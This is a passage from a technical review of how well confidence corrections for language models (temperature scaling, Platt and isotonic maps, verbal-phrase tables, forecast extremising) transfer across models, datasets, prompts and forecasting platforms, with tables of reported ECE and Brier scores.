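A correction fitted on one model can fail on another even when the questions stay the same. The temperature fitted on GSM8K was 3.90 for Qwen and 1.82 for Llama. Using Qwen's temperature on Llama gave an ECE of 0.824, which is exactly Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, so the corrected confidence must have dropped to almost zero. Temperature scaling of a single stated probability could not do this, because it cannot move a probability from above 50% to below it. Here the temperature acts on the scores of every token in the vocabulary, and a high value spreads the probability over all of them.

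Qwen's isotonic map did similar damage when applied to Llama's answers. The reported ECE (0.624) and Brier score (0.534) match what would result from giving every answer a probability of about 20%. This probably happened because nearly all of Qwen's own confidences were at the very top of the scale, so the rest of the map depended on a few untypical answers. Llama's slightly lower confidences fell into that part.

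Some transferred corrections lower ECE but leave the model underconfident, because ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, not its direction. Qwen's GSMHard temperature cut Llama's ECE on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.304. The remaining error is consistent with an average confidence of about 5% on answers that were right 35% of the time, which would be 30 points of underconfidence in place of the original 62 points of overconfidence.

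### Does the intercept move as Bayes' rule predicts?

If two question types differ only in the proportion of right answers, the Platt slope should stay the same and the intercept should change by the difference in the log-odds of accuracy. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* does not check this, but its fitted parameters make a check possible. The paper fits a slope and an intercept for five models to a measure called p(True). To compute it, the researchers ask the model, after it has answered, whether its answer is true or false, and divide the internal probability of "True" by the sum of the probabilities of "True" and "False".

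| Model | Right on GSM8K and GSMHard | Slopes | Intercepts | Change in intercept | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.4%, 35.0% | 0.53, 0.57 | 0.48, −1.74 | −2.22 | −2.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.5%, 25.8% | 0.65, 0.79 | 1.07, −1.36 | −2.43 | −2.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 65.0%, 32.0% | 0.054, 0.065 | 0.46, −1.29 | −1.75 | −1.37 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.8%, 70.1% | 0.18, 0.11 | 1.70, −0.18 | −1.88 | −1.86 |
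| Qwen3 8B | 95.8%, 81.0% | 0.39, 0.52 | 1.54, −1.38 | −2.92 | −1.68 |

The prediction is within 0.15 for three models, 0.38 off for DeepSeek-R1 8B and 1.24 off for Qwen3 8B. For Llama 3.1 8B, the prediction would have been good enough to use. The GSM8K map turns a p(True) of 95% into 88%. With its intercept lowered by 2.16, the same map gives 47%, and the map fitted on GSMHard gives 48%.

Qwen3 8B fits the prediction badly partly because its slope changed too. The intercept describes the map at a p(True) of 50%, but this model's p(True) averaged about 99% on both sets. With slopes of 0.39 and 0.52, the two maps differ by less at high values than at 50%. They differ by exactly the predicted 1.68 at a p(True) of 99.993%, which may well be close to a typical value for this model. The near-perfect result for Qwen3 4B is less convincing for the same reason. Its slope changed in the opposite direction,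 so at 99.993% its two maps differ by about 2.55 instead of the predicted 1.86.

The agreement is also weaker evidence for label shift than it may seem, because Platt scaling matches the average corrected probability to the accuracy on the fitting questions. If a model's p(True) is about as high on both sets and the slope hardly changes, the intercept will almost inevitably follow accuracy. The check does show that, for the two Llama models at least, differences in accuracy explain most of the difference between the GSM8K and GSMHard corrections.

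If so, a correction should carry over between sets on which the model is about equally accurate. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B on SVAMP, another set of school mathematics problems. It answered 82.7% correctly, almost the same as on GSM8K. The fitted slope and intercept were 0.54 and 0.43, compared with 0.53 and 0.48 on GSM8K. Both corrections turn a p(True) of 95% into 88%, so either could have replaced the other.

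However, similar accuracy on two sets of questions does not guarantee that a correction will transfer between them. Qwen3 4B was right on 93.8% of GSM8K and 94.3% of SVAMP, but the correction fitted on SVAMP had an intercept of 6.02 and a slope of −0.30, which reverses the ranking of the answers. At that accuracy, the model would have answered only about 40 of the 700 fitting questions wrongly, and nearly all its p(True) values were close to 100%, so a few answers could determine the slope. The two corrections agree at a p(True) of about 99.99%, but the GSM8K correction turns 90% into 89%, while the SVAMP correction turns it into 99.5%. The SVAMP correction could pass a test on more SVAMP questions and still fail on questions that made the model less sure.

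### A few labelled answers from the new questions

Fitting a new correction to the target questions, instead of transferring one, can take few labelled answers. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, 50 were enough to improve Llama 3.1 8B's calibration substantially on all three mathematics sets. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, a temperature fitted on 16 answers from the target task gave a better average Brier score than one fitted on 24 answers from another task, and it worsened the score less often. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a Platt map fitted on 16 target answers lowered the Brier score from 0.232 to 0.180 and did not worsen it on any task, whereas Platt maps from other tasks raised it to 0.284.

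With so few labels, the simpler map can be safer. For the eight small judges, temperature scaling on 16 answers did better than Platt scaling on the same 16 (0.243 against 0.278). Small judges that state extreme probabilities gain a lot from any move towards 50%, and a second parameter mostly adds a risk of a bad fit.

Llama needed fewer labels on GSMHard than on GSM8K or SVAMP before its calibration improved reliably. The researchers attribute this to the small number of mistakes in a small sample of easy questions, which makes overconfidence hard to measure. At its accuracy on each set, Llama would get about 9 of 50 GSM8K questions wrong, compared with about 32 of 50 GSMHard questions. Another reason may be that calibration on GSMHard had more room to improve. Even a crude correction helps when average confidence is 62 points too high, but an excess of 17 points requires a more accurate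 correction.

When labels are scarce, the researchers suggest choosing more questions that the model got wrong. This changes the proportion of right answers in the fitting set, and hence the intercept, which would then need correcting. If a model answers 90% of a question type correctly but half of the chosen answers are wrong, the fitted intercept will be about 2.2 too low. Correcting it would mean adding that amount back or giving the wrong answers less weight in the fit.

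## Does a correction survive a change in how the question or the confidence is asked?

A correction depends on the wording and format of the questions as well as their content. Someone might fit a correction on a multiple-choice test, which is easy to mark, and then use it on open questions about the same subject. They might also reword the prompt, ask for three possible answers instead of one, or accept "fairly confident" in place of a number. The correction stays valid only if answers given with the same stated confidence, such as 80%, are right as often as before.

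### Multiple choice and open answers

Giving a model multiple-choice options raises its accuracy even when it knows no more about the answers. Suppose a model states 80% for a group of open questions, but knows the answers to half of them and has no idea about the rest. With four options, it also guesses a quarter of the rest correctly, which raises its accuracy from 50% to 62.5%. If it still states 80%, a correction fitted on the open version lowers that to 50%, which is 12.5 points too low for the multiple-choice version.

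Offering answer options can raise accuracy by more than guessing alone would. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With options, the models averaged 91% accuracy on SciQ and 75% on MMLU. Without options, they averaged 49% across SciQ, MMLU and TriviaQA. The comparison is rough because TriviaQA has no multiple-choice version, but guessing alone would raise 49% only to about 62%. Models can also recognise a correct option they could not have recalled, and some exam questions make little sense without their options.

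On open questions, these models stated an average confidence of 91% in their right answers and 81% in their wrong ones. A correction fitted to those answers has to lower most stated values to around 50%. If the models state similar values when they are given answer options, the same correction would make them underconfident by more than 30 points.

The marking rule also affects how often answers with a stated probability of 80% count as correct. Kim and Kang normally accepted an open answer if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it. When they required an exact match, accuracy fell from 49% to 39%, although the answers and stated probabilities were the same. A correction fitted with lenient marking would therefore give probabilities about ten points too high, on average, under strict marking.

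### The model's own answer and a supplied one

People also use models to check answers from other sources, such as a colleague or another model. To test this use, Kim and Kang put an answer where the model's own guess would go and had the model add only the probability. The prompt did not say who had written the answer. The table shows the average stated probability across five models and four question sets.

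| Answer the model rated | Mean stated probability |
|---|---|
| Its own, when right | 91% |
| Its own, when wrong | 81% |
| The reference answer | 82% |
| Another model's wrong answer to the question | 76% |
| The right answer to a different question | 18% |

These averages come from different sets of questions, so paired comparisons are more informative. Over 12,540 pairs, the models gave the reference answer a probability only 5.6 points higher on average than another model's wrong answer to the same question. They gave it a higher probability in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and a lower one in 22%. They gave answers to other questions 18%, so they could reject an answer that didn't fit, but they were much worse at telling whether a plausible answer was right.

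The wording of a right answer affected the models' confidence more than whether the answer was right. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models gave the main form 11 points more confidence than the first alternative. When the researchers used that alternative as the right answer, the models were slightly more confident in the wrong answers than in the right ones. The main form is usually how the models would have written the answer, so familiarity may explain part of the difference.

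On questions they had got wrong, the models also gave their own answer a probability 4.4 points higher than another model's wrong answer. Giving a model its own answer back changed its average stated probability by at most 2.2 points, so the procedure itself is not the cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found a related effect, in which chat models were less confident in an answer when the prompt attributed it to the user.

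The models state nearly the same probability for right and wrong answers, so a correction changes almost every stated probability to the share of right answers in the fitting set. When the answers are supplied, whoever builds the set chooses that share. If half of the supplied answers are wrong, as in HaluEval, and the model states 80% for all of them, the correction turns 80% into 50%. The corrected probabilities would then be 40 points too low for a system that is right 90% of the time. Kim and Kang therefore advise calibrating such checks on answers from the same source as the answers being checked. Their models were small and did not reason before stating a probability, and stronger models may well be better at spotting plausible mistakes.

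### One number and several candidates

Wu and colleagues also compared four ways of asking for confidence on SimpleQA, where the models were severely overconfident:

- **Direct:** the model gives an answer and a probability in one reply.
- **Self-reflection:** the model answers, and a second prompt asks it to assess the proposed answer as an expert evaluator.
- **Top-k:** the model gives its three most likely answers with probabilities that add up to 100%, and the one with the highest probability counts as its answer.
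- **Top-k with self-reflection:** the model lists three answers, and a second prompt asks it to divide 100% between them.

The table gives the Behavioral Alignment Score, on which higher is better.

| Model | Direct | Self-reflection | Top-k | Top-k with self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.86 | −0.94 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| GPT-oss-120B | −0.66 | −0.61 | −0.22 | −0.31 |
| Grok-3 Mini | −0.86 | −0.92 | −0.50 | −0.58 |
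| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | −2.05 | −0.25 | −0.54 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −3.60 | −0.61 | −2.23 |

Top-k gave the best score for all five models. Each alternative to direct asking also improved the ECE, but accuracy and the quality of the ranking from most to least confident stayed about the same. The method mainly lowered the stated numbers. Llama 3.3, which is right on 19.4% of SimpleQA, would score −2.97 if it gave every answer a confidence of a little over 99%, and −0.25 if it gave about 69%.

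Requiring the probabilities to add up to 100% changes what they mean. A model that gives its three candidate answers 50%, 30% and 20% leaves no probability for all three being wrong. Its 50% is then the chance that the first candidate is right if one of the three is. If the right answer is among the three only 60% of the time, the first candidate is right 30% of the time.

The requirement also means the highest probability must be at least 33.3%, because it is the largest of three numbers that add up to 100%. If Llama 3.3 follows the instruction, it must therefore be overconfident by at least 14 points on average. For Phi-4, which is right on 8.5% of the questions, the minimum is 25 points. Top-k numbers therefore still need correcting on hard questions, but with a different correction from direct numbers.

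A rough calculation for Llama 3.3 shows how much the correction differs between direct and top-k answers. If the model was overconfident at every level, its confidence in direct answers averaged about 87.5%. Lowering that to its accuracy of 19.4% takes a shift of −3.37 in log-odds. If a typical top-k answer has a confidence of 69%, the same shift lowers it to 7%, which is 12 points too low. A shift fitted on the top-k answers would lower a direct answer's 87.5% only to 43%, which is 24 points too high.

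### A reworded prompt

Results changed little when Shen reran Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA with a reworded prompt. Accuracy changed by at most four percentage points, and the median stated confidence stayed between 90% and 95%, although accuracy ranged from 27% to 78% across the models. Recalibration still reduced the ECE to 0.09 or less. The best temperature for Gemma 3 1B was again the highest value allowed. Shen concludes that the overconfidence comes from the models rather than from one prompt.

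Discrimination may have changed a little more than Shen suggests. The AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.58 with the new wording, compared with 0.49 for Gemma, 0.52 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen with the original. Changes of this size could be noise, since the test had only 617 questions.

The experiment shows that recalibration works with either wording, but it doesn't show that one map works for both. The figures suggest that a shared map would do reasonably well. With discrimination this weak, a fitted Platt map is nearly flat, so its output barely changes whether the model states 90% or 95%, and a four-point change in accuracy would put the map off by only about four points.

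Shen's result is compatible with the large differences Wu and colleagues found. Both of Shen's prompts asked for an option and a confidence in that option, so the number meant the same thing in each. The top-k prompt instead makes the model consider alternatives and divide 100% between them. The two studies also measured success differently. On the Behavioral Alignment Score, a wrong answer scores −5.9 at 99.9% confidence and −2.0 at 95%, but lowering the confidence by those five points barely affects the ECE. A prompt that only makes a model avoid extreme values can therefore greatly improve the Behavioral Alignment Score while improving the ECE only slightly.

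Neither study found a large change in accuracy, and in Wu and colleagues' comparison the ranking of answers by confidence hardly changed. This suggests prompts mostly alter the scale on which a model reports its confidence. A new monotone map can correct for the change in scale, but fitting it requires labelled answers collected with the new prompt.

Internal probabilities are much more sensitive to the prompt. In their main experiment, Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and measured the average probability of its tokens, first after the question alone and then after the full prompt that had produced the answer. The average rose from 15% to 73%, and the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. Most of the AUROC improvement came from parts of the prompt other than the request for a probability, such as the instruction to give only a short guess. Two prompts may therefore need different corrections even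 if neither mentions confidence.

The researchers also fitted corrections to the token probabilities from one prompt and applied them to the token probabilities from the other. The table shows the resulting Brier scores beside the scores for corrections fitted and applied to the same prompt.

| Fitted on | Used on | Isotonic | Platt | Fitted on the right prompt (isotonic, Platt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
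| Full prompt | Bare question | 0.320 | 0.328 | 0.196, 0.200 |
| Bare question | Full prompt | 0.319 | 0.219 | 0.170, 0.170 |

Three of the four transfers did worse than giving every answer 50%, which scores 0.25. The answers and their accuracy were the same in both cases, so only the prompt can explain the failure. The result does not apply directly to stated probabilities, but it does mean a correction for internal probabilities should be used only with the prompt it was fitted on.

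### From numbers to words

Many people would rather read "fairly certain" than "64%", and the accuracy of a phrase can be measured too. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to answer questions and add a phrase to show their confidence. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" 31 times and was right 20 of those times, or 64.5%. Repeating this for every phrase gives a calibration map, a table that converts each phrase to a probability.

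The researchers built such tables on seven datasets, covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law. When they used a table on new questions from the same dataset, the average ECE was 8.2%. On a different dataset it was 17.7%, slightly worse than the 16.6% for the models' uncorrected numbers. GPT-4o's uncorrected numbers had an ECE of 7.6%, which was better than the 8.6% for its phrases even with a table from the same dataset.

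Phrases fail to transfer partly because their accuracy depends on how hard the dataset is. The correlation between a phrase's accuracy on a dataset and the model's overall accuracy there averaged 0.76. Raising or lowering the probabilities for all phrases together, as an intercept does, could correct for this, but not for changes in how the phrases rank by accuracy. The average rank correlation between datasets was only 0.21, so a phrase that indicated relatively high accuracy on one dataset often did not on another.

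Some of this disorder could be noise, because the analysis included phrases that a model had used only ten times, which leaves a margin of error of about 23 points. But the correlation was 0.21 even when Liu and colleagues kept only phrases with at least 100 uses. Here too, rewording the prompt mattered less than changing the dataset. Five versions gave similar results when the researchers tried them with two models on four datasets.

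A lookup table gives each phrase one number, although readers may understand "likely" as anything from 60% to 90%. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, represent a phrase by a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 with two adjustable parameters. "Maybe", for example, can be a symmetric hump centred on 50%. Their calibration map replaces phrases with other phrases:

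1. For each pair of phrases, estimate how much the calibration error would change if the second replaced the first.
2. Find the set of replacements that lowers the error most without changing too much how often each phrase occurs. This is an optimal transport problem, a standard way of finding the cheapest way to move quantities from one set of places to another.
3. Apply the replacements, which can be partial. The map might change 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe".

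The researchers fitted the method on half of SciQ and half of TruthfulQA, then tested it on the other halves. The models chose from 12 phrases, each counted as the mean of its distribution. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | Question set | Numbers | Phrases | Phrases after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SciQ | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
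| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SciQ | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | TruthfulQA | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | SciQ | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | TruthfulQA | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Confidence stated in phrases was better calibrated than confidence stated in numbers in every case, so a correction fitted on numbers would tend to overcorrect phrases. Phrases lose most of this advantage once the numbers are corrected, since Platt scaling brought the numbers' expected calibration error down to between 0.03 and 0.12. The researchers did not apply a correction fitted on one question set to the other, but the results suggest that it could transfer poorly, because GPT-4o's and Claude's phrases needed no correction on SciQ and a large one on TruthfulQA.

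Corrections to people's stated confidence can also fail to transfer between types of question. Wang and colleagues compared 2,662 chest X-ray reports with more detailed CT scans. They found that radiologists were generally underconfident about atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) but overconfident about infection, so a single rule for replacing "likely" would not suit both diagnoses.

Yeh and colleagues also use Beta distributions, and their corrections to the wording of whole answers helped in every transfer. The mean of each distribution is how confident an answer sounds, as rated by the three judging models, and the spread reflects how much their ratings differ. Platt scaling corrects only the mean. The method then rewords the answer using the hedging phrases whose distributions are closest to the corrected one.

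The method can also start from other measures of confidence, such as the agreement between 20 sampled answers, which is high when most of them mean the same thing. The table shows how much the ECE of the wording fell, averaged over five models.

| Starting measure | Fitted on | Used on MMLU | Used on SQuAD 2.0 | Used on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | MMLU | 38% | 21% | 12% |
| Wording | SQuAD 2.0 | 22% | 43% | 35% |
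| Wording | TruthfulQA | 22% | 47% | 40% |
| Agreement | MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| Agreement | SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| Agreement | TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

These results need not contradict those of Liu and colleagues, because the two studies use different baselines. Yeh and colleagues start from wording that was overconfident on all three sets, whereas Liu and colleagues compare transferred phrase tables with the models' own numbers, which is a harder test. In both studies, corrections worked less well when transferred. With wording as the baseline, corrections from the same set reduced the ECE by 40% on average, and those from another set reduced it by 26%.

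With agreement as the starting measure, the loss was smaller, from 51% to 44%. Internal token probabilities did about as well across sets, with a mean reduction of 45%, so the averages do not clearly support Yeh and colleagues' conclusion that agreement transfers best of the three measures they tried. Agreement and token probabilities both did much better than wording, possibly because they depend less on a model's habits of expression.

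## Do corrections carry over between kinds of forecasting question?

Corrections for factual answers mostly lower the model's confidence, but forecasts of future events sometimes need the opposite. A cautious forecasting system might state 60% for events that happen 70% of the time and 40% for events that happen 30% of the time, so its probabilities need to move away from 50%. A correction fitted on factual questions could make these forecasts worse by moving them closer to 50%. A temperature of 2, for example, would change the 60% to 55%.

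One possible reason for the difference is that on a factual question, a model rates an answer it chose itself, and it may have chosen a wrong one because it looked convincing. On a forecasting question, someone else chose the event, so the probabilities can be too close to 50% or too far from it, which a slope can correct, or too high or too low for every event, which requires an intercept. Researchers call both errors "overconfident", although they need different corrections.

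### Extremising averaged forecasts

Forecasters mostly use extremising, which pushes a probability further from 50%, on averages of several forecasts. Suppose two people start from 50% and each finds evidence that justifies 70%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who had both would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 = 5.4, and arrive at 84%. In log-odds, 84% is twice as far from 50% as the 70% average, so the right slope is 2. If both people read the same article, 70% is right and the slope should be 1. The right amount of extremising therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which may differ between kinds of question.

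The usual formula averages the log-odds of n forecasts and multiplies the result by a factor d:

log-odds of the combined forecast = (d / n) · Σ logit(pᵢ).

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is the same as Platt scaling with slope d and no intercept, applied to a geometric average of the forecasts. The paper sets d to √3 ≈ 1.73, a value Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022 for combining several experts' estimates. This slope is equivalent to a temperature of 0.58. It raises the log-odds of a 60% forecast from 0.405 to 0.702, which corresponds to 67%. The log-odds of a 90% forecast rise from 2.197 to 3.806, or 98%.

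Applying the slope lowers the expected Brier score only if the event's true frequency is closer to the corrected forecast than to the original. The third column of the table gives the midpoint between the two forecasts, which the true frequency has to exceed. The last column shows how much the expected Brier score rises if the original forecast was exactly right.

| Forecast | After a slope of √3 | True frequency must exceed | Cost if the forecast was right |
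|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 63% | 0.005 |
| 70% | 81% | 76% | 0.013 |
| 80% | 92% | 86% | 0.014 |
| 90% | 98% | 94% | 0.006 |

### What the AIA Forecaster gained

The AIA Forecaster runs ten agents on each question, by default with OpenAI's o3 model. Each agent searches the news independently and gives a probability. A supervising model then looks for disagreements among the ten and searches for evidence that might settle them. If it is highly confident in its new forecast, the system uses that forecast instead of the average of the ten. Otherwise, the system uses the average. The last step applies the slope of √3.

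Alur and colleagues chose this step because they found that language models hedge. They describe models stating 60% for events with a true probability of 85%, and think training on human feedback is the likely cause. Changing the prompt helped little. In one example, o3 estimated a chance above 99% that a swimming world record would survive a typical week, but stated 97% for the question to allow for unknown risks. The slope raises that to 99.8%. Another example is less convincing. The model stated a 60% chance that a bond index would rise over a month, which it had done about 61% of the time in the past. The index rose, but one rise does not show that 60% was too low, and the slope would raise the forecast to 67%, well above the historical rate.

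Averaging may explain part of the hedging. Alur and colleagues also applied the correction to the median forecasts of superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. The best slope was 1.72 for the superforecasters and 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster. Human feedback training cannot explain the superforecasters' caution, but averaging might, because each median combined forecasts from about eight people.

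The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly publishes yes-or-no questions about future events. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and others ask whether a figure in a dataset, such as a share price, will rise. Alur and colleagues tested several corrections on 498 questions from July 2024. They also fitted the corrections on an older set of questions that Halawi and colleagues released in 2024, which makes this a test of transfer. The table shows Brier scores. The uncorrected forecasts scored 0.1140.

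| Correction | Fixed slope of √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on the older benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremised average of log-odds | 0.1085 | | |
| Isotonic regression | | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

For the middle column, the researchers corrected each question with a map fitted on all the others. When they fitted the maps on the older benchmark, Platt scaling kept about half of its gain and isotonic regression kept about a seventh. The fixed slope, which needs no fitting, did better than any of the transferred maps.

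These gains may be partly due to the supervisor. The uncorrected score of 0.1140 is also the score of a plain average of ten forecasts, while 0.1076 is the score of the complete system, including the supervisor. With the supervisor but no correction, the system scored 0.1125. If that is the right baseline, the fixed slope gained 0.0049 instead of 0.0064, the transferred Platt map still helped a little, and the transferred isotonic map made the forecasts slightly worse.

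### The same slope on a later forecaster

One of the AIA Forecaster's authors later helped to test the slope on another system. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline for a method that reconciles contradictory forecasts. Applying the slope to their forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search, made its Brier score slightly worse, raising it from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They report no test of whether this increase could be due to chance. They also tried no other slope, so the best value might still be a little above 1.

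The slope acted on single forecasts, which is probably the most important difference from the AIA Forecaster. Yuan and colleagues at one point call the input an ensemble mean, but its score of 0.1517 is the score of a single run. The average of ten runs scored 0.1417. Averaging ten runs removes nine tenths of the variance between them, so the improvement implies that a typical run was about 11 percentage points away from the model's average forecast for the question. The same calculation for the AIA Forecaster gives about 7 points. This random variation makes some forecasts too extreme, and a slope above 1 makes those even more extreme. Applying the slope to the ten-run average would have tested this explanation, but the paper doesn't report that result.

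The two tests also used different questions. Yuan and colleagues used ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026, and gave the 243 market questions the same total weight as the 1,344 dataset questions. In the AIA Forecaster's test, only 76 of the 498 questions came from markets. The AIA Forecaster also saw the market price for those questions, while Yuan and colleagues blocked prediction-market websites. A forecaster with less information is more often on the wrong side of 50%, where applying the slope always increases the error.

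The prompt is less likely to explain the result. GPT-5.1's instructions said the scoring would penalise overconfidence. If that warning had any effect, it should have made the model more cautious and so made extremising more useful.

The forecasts may also have needed an intercept. When Yuan and colleagues multiplied every probability by the same factor below 1, the Brier score fell to 0.1498, which suggests the model's probabilities were too high.

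A slope can also amplify contradictions. Yuan and colleagues asked the model for the probability of each event and of its negation, which should add up to 100%. The sum was typically off by about 22 points before the correction and 27 points after it. For example, if a model gives 60% to both "will happen" and "will not happen", the slope raises the total from 120% to 134%.

An intercept has a different problem with negated questions. An intercept that lowers the probability of "yes" helps when that probability is too high. But if the question is negated, the same intercept lowers the probability that the event will not happen, and so raises the probability that it will. The right intercept therefore depends on how the questions are phrased as well as on their subject.

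### One offset for each source

A correction can make some allowance for the kind of question. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a forecasting agent that searches the web and keeps a running summary of its evidence and current probability. He corrects its forecasts with hierarchical Platt scaling:

corrected probability = σ(a · logit(p) + b + δₛ).

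All sources share the slope a and the intercept b, and each source s also has its own offset δₛ. The fit minimises the log loss plus a penalty, λ · Σ δₛ², with λ = 1. The penalty keeps an offset close to zero unless the data clearly support a larger one. If the log loss is a sum over n questions from a source, and their corrected probabilities are around q, the offset keeps roughly this share of the value it would have without the penalty:

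n · q(1 − q) / (n · q(1 − q) + 2λ).

With probabilities around 10%, that comes to 85% for a source with 126 questions and 31% for one with 10. A source that was not in the fit has no offset, so its forecasts would get only the shared correction.

Murphy tested the agent on ForecastBench questions from two dates in 2025. The nine sources differ greatly in how often the answer is "yes".

| Source | Typical question | Questions | Yes, 26 October | Yes, 9 November |
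|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Prediction market | 126 | 13% | 8% |
| Manifold | Prediction market | 44 | 22% | 15% |
| Metaculus | Forecasting platform | 20 | 10% | 20% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Forecasting platform | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| ACLED | Will armed conflict or protest increase? | 40 | 25% | 0% |
| DBnomics | Will it be warmer at a French weather station? | 40 | 95% | 80% |
| FRED | Will an economic indicator rise? | 40 | 60% | 55% |
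| Wikipedia | Will a vaccine for a given disease exist? | 40 | 20% | 25% |
| Yahoo Finance | Will a share price rise? | 40 | 20% | 45% |

Murphy justifies the offsets by saying that the model "tends to be overconfident on polymarket questions but underconfident on dbnomics". "Overconfident" must mean here that the probabilities of "yes" were too high, and "underconfident" that they were too low, because an offset moves all of a source's probabilities in the same direction. An offset of −0.5, for example, lowers 80% to 71%, which is closer to 50%, but it also lowers 20% to 13%, which is further away. Only about 11% of the Polymarket questions ended in "yes", so most forecasts there were probably below 50%, and a negative offset would move them further from it. If forecasts were too far from 50% on one source and too close to it on another, each source would need its own slope.

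Also, the DBnomics forecasts come from a simple statistical method, not a language model. Murphy found that the model handled seasonal data badly, so for these questions the system counts how often past temperatures at that time of year were above the threshold. The underconfidence of these forecasts therefore comes from the statistical method.

Murphy found no statistically clear overall gain from the correction for the main model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, showed small gains on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. Ordinary Platt scaling, which applies the same correction to every question, added 0.72 points when the model was given the market's or platform's own forecast and 1.48 when it was not. The hierarchical version added 0.98 and 1.80, so most of the gain came from the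 shared correction. With the hierarchical correction, Gemini's scores still ranged from 90.7 on Manifold to 49.6 on Yahoo Finance, where share prices are close to unpredictable and a correction can't add the information needed to forecast them.

Murphy acknowledges that even these modest gains may be overstated and do not establish how well the correction would work on unseen questions. The test leaves out one forecast at a time and fits the correction on the rest, but the 791 outcomes come from only 355 distinct questions, because the benchmark repeats some questions at both dates and checks many of them after 7, 30 and 90 days. When the test leaves out the 30-day outcome of a question about a swimming record, the fit can still include the 7-day and 90-day outcomes, which are almost certainly the same. The test also does not show whether the correction transfers to another source, since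 the fit always includes forecasts from the same source.

An offset may not last even within a source. Share prices rose in 20% of the Yahoo Finance questions from October and 45% of those from November. If the forecasts were all at 50%, an unpenalised correction fitted on the October questions would lower them to 20%, which would be 25 points too low for the November questions two weeks later. Each figure comes from only 20 questions, and share prices tend to move together, so the offset might mostly reflect whether the market happened to fall.

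### From Metaculus and Polymarket to Kalshi

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of transfer between kinds of forecasting question. They collected 11,355 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, more than half of them about politics, and asked seven language models directly for probabilities. The models' forecasts were overconfident, unlike those of the AIA Forecaster, so the direction of the correction can change even between systems that forecast similar events.

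The researchers fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on questions that resolved between April and July 2025, then tested them on questions from the same platforms that resolved from August onwards. Their Platt scaling works on the probability itself, not its log-odds. Both methods lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of all seven models. For Claude Sonnet 4, Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.104 to 0.034 and the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129.

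Much of this gain may come from learning that most events do not happen. The answer was "no" for 83% of the test questions. Stating 17% for every event would give a Brier score of 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.141. After Platt scaling, four of the seven models scored slightly worse than that.

Dai and colleagues also propose the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, a correction that uses the text of the question as well as the original forecast. A small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, takes both and returns a distribution over possible probabilities, whose mean is the corrected forecast. They trained it on outcomes and on human forecasts, so it also learned how much people disagreed about each event. Because it can adjust two forecasts of 70% differently when the questions differ, it can improve discrimination, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC from 0.723 to 0.742.

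They then applied the corrections to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. More than half of these were about finance. The table shows the ECE for the two models in this test.

| Model | Questions | No correction | Platt | Isotonic | Calibrator that reads the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-32B | Kalshi | 0.097 | 0.148 | 0.141 | 0.059 |
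| Qwen3-8B | Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.164 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| Qwen3-8B | Kalshi | 0.116 | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.061 |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression helped both models on the original platforms but made calibration worse on Kalshi. Platt scaling raised Qwen3-32B's Brier score on Kalshi from 0.238 to 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by stating 50% every time.

A change in how often events happen could explain much of this failure. After Platt scaling, the two models' forecasts were on the correct side of 50% for about 82% of questions on the original platforms, close to the 83% they would have reached by always predicting "no". On Kalshi, they were on the correct side for about 60%. If nearly all the corrected forecasts were again below 50%, about 40% of the Kalshi events happened, compared with 17% on the original platforms. Under label shift, the correction's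 intercept would then have to rise by logit(0.40) − logit(0.17) = 1.18, and a forecast that the original correction set to 20% should instead be 45%.

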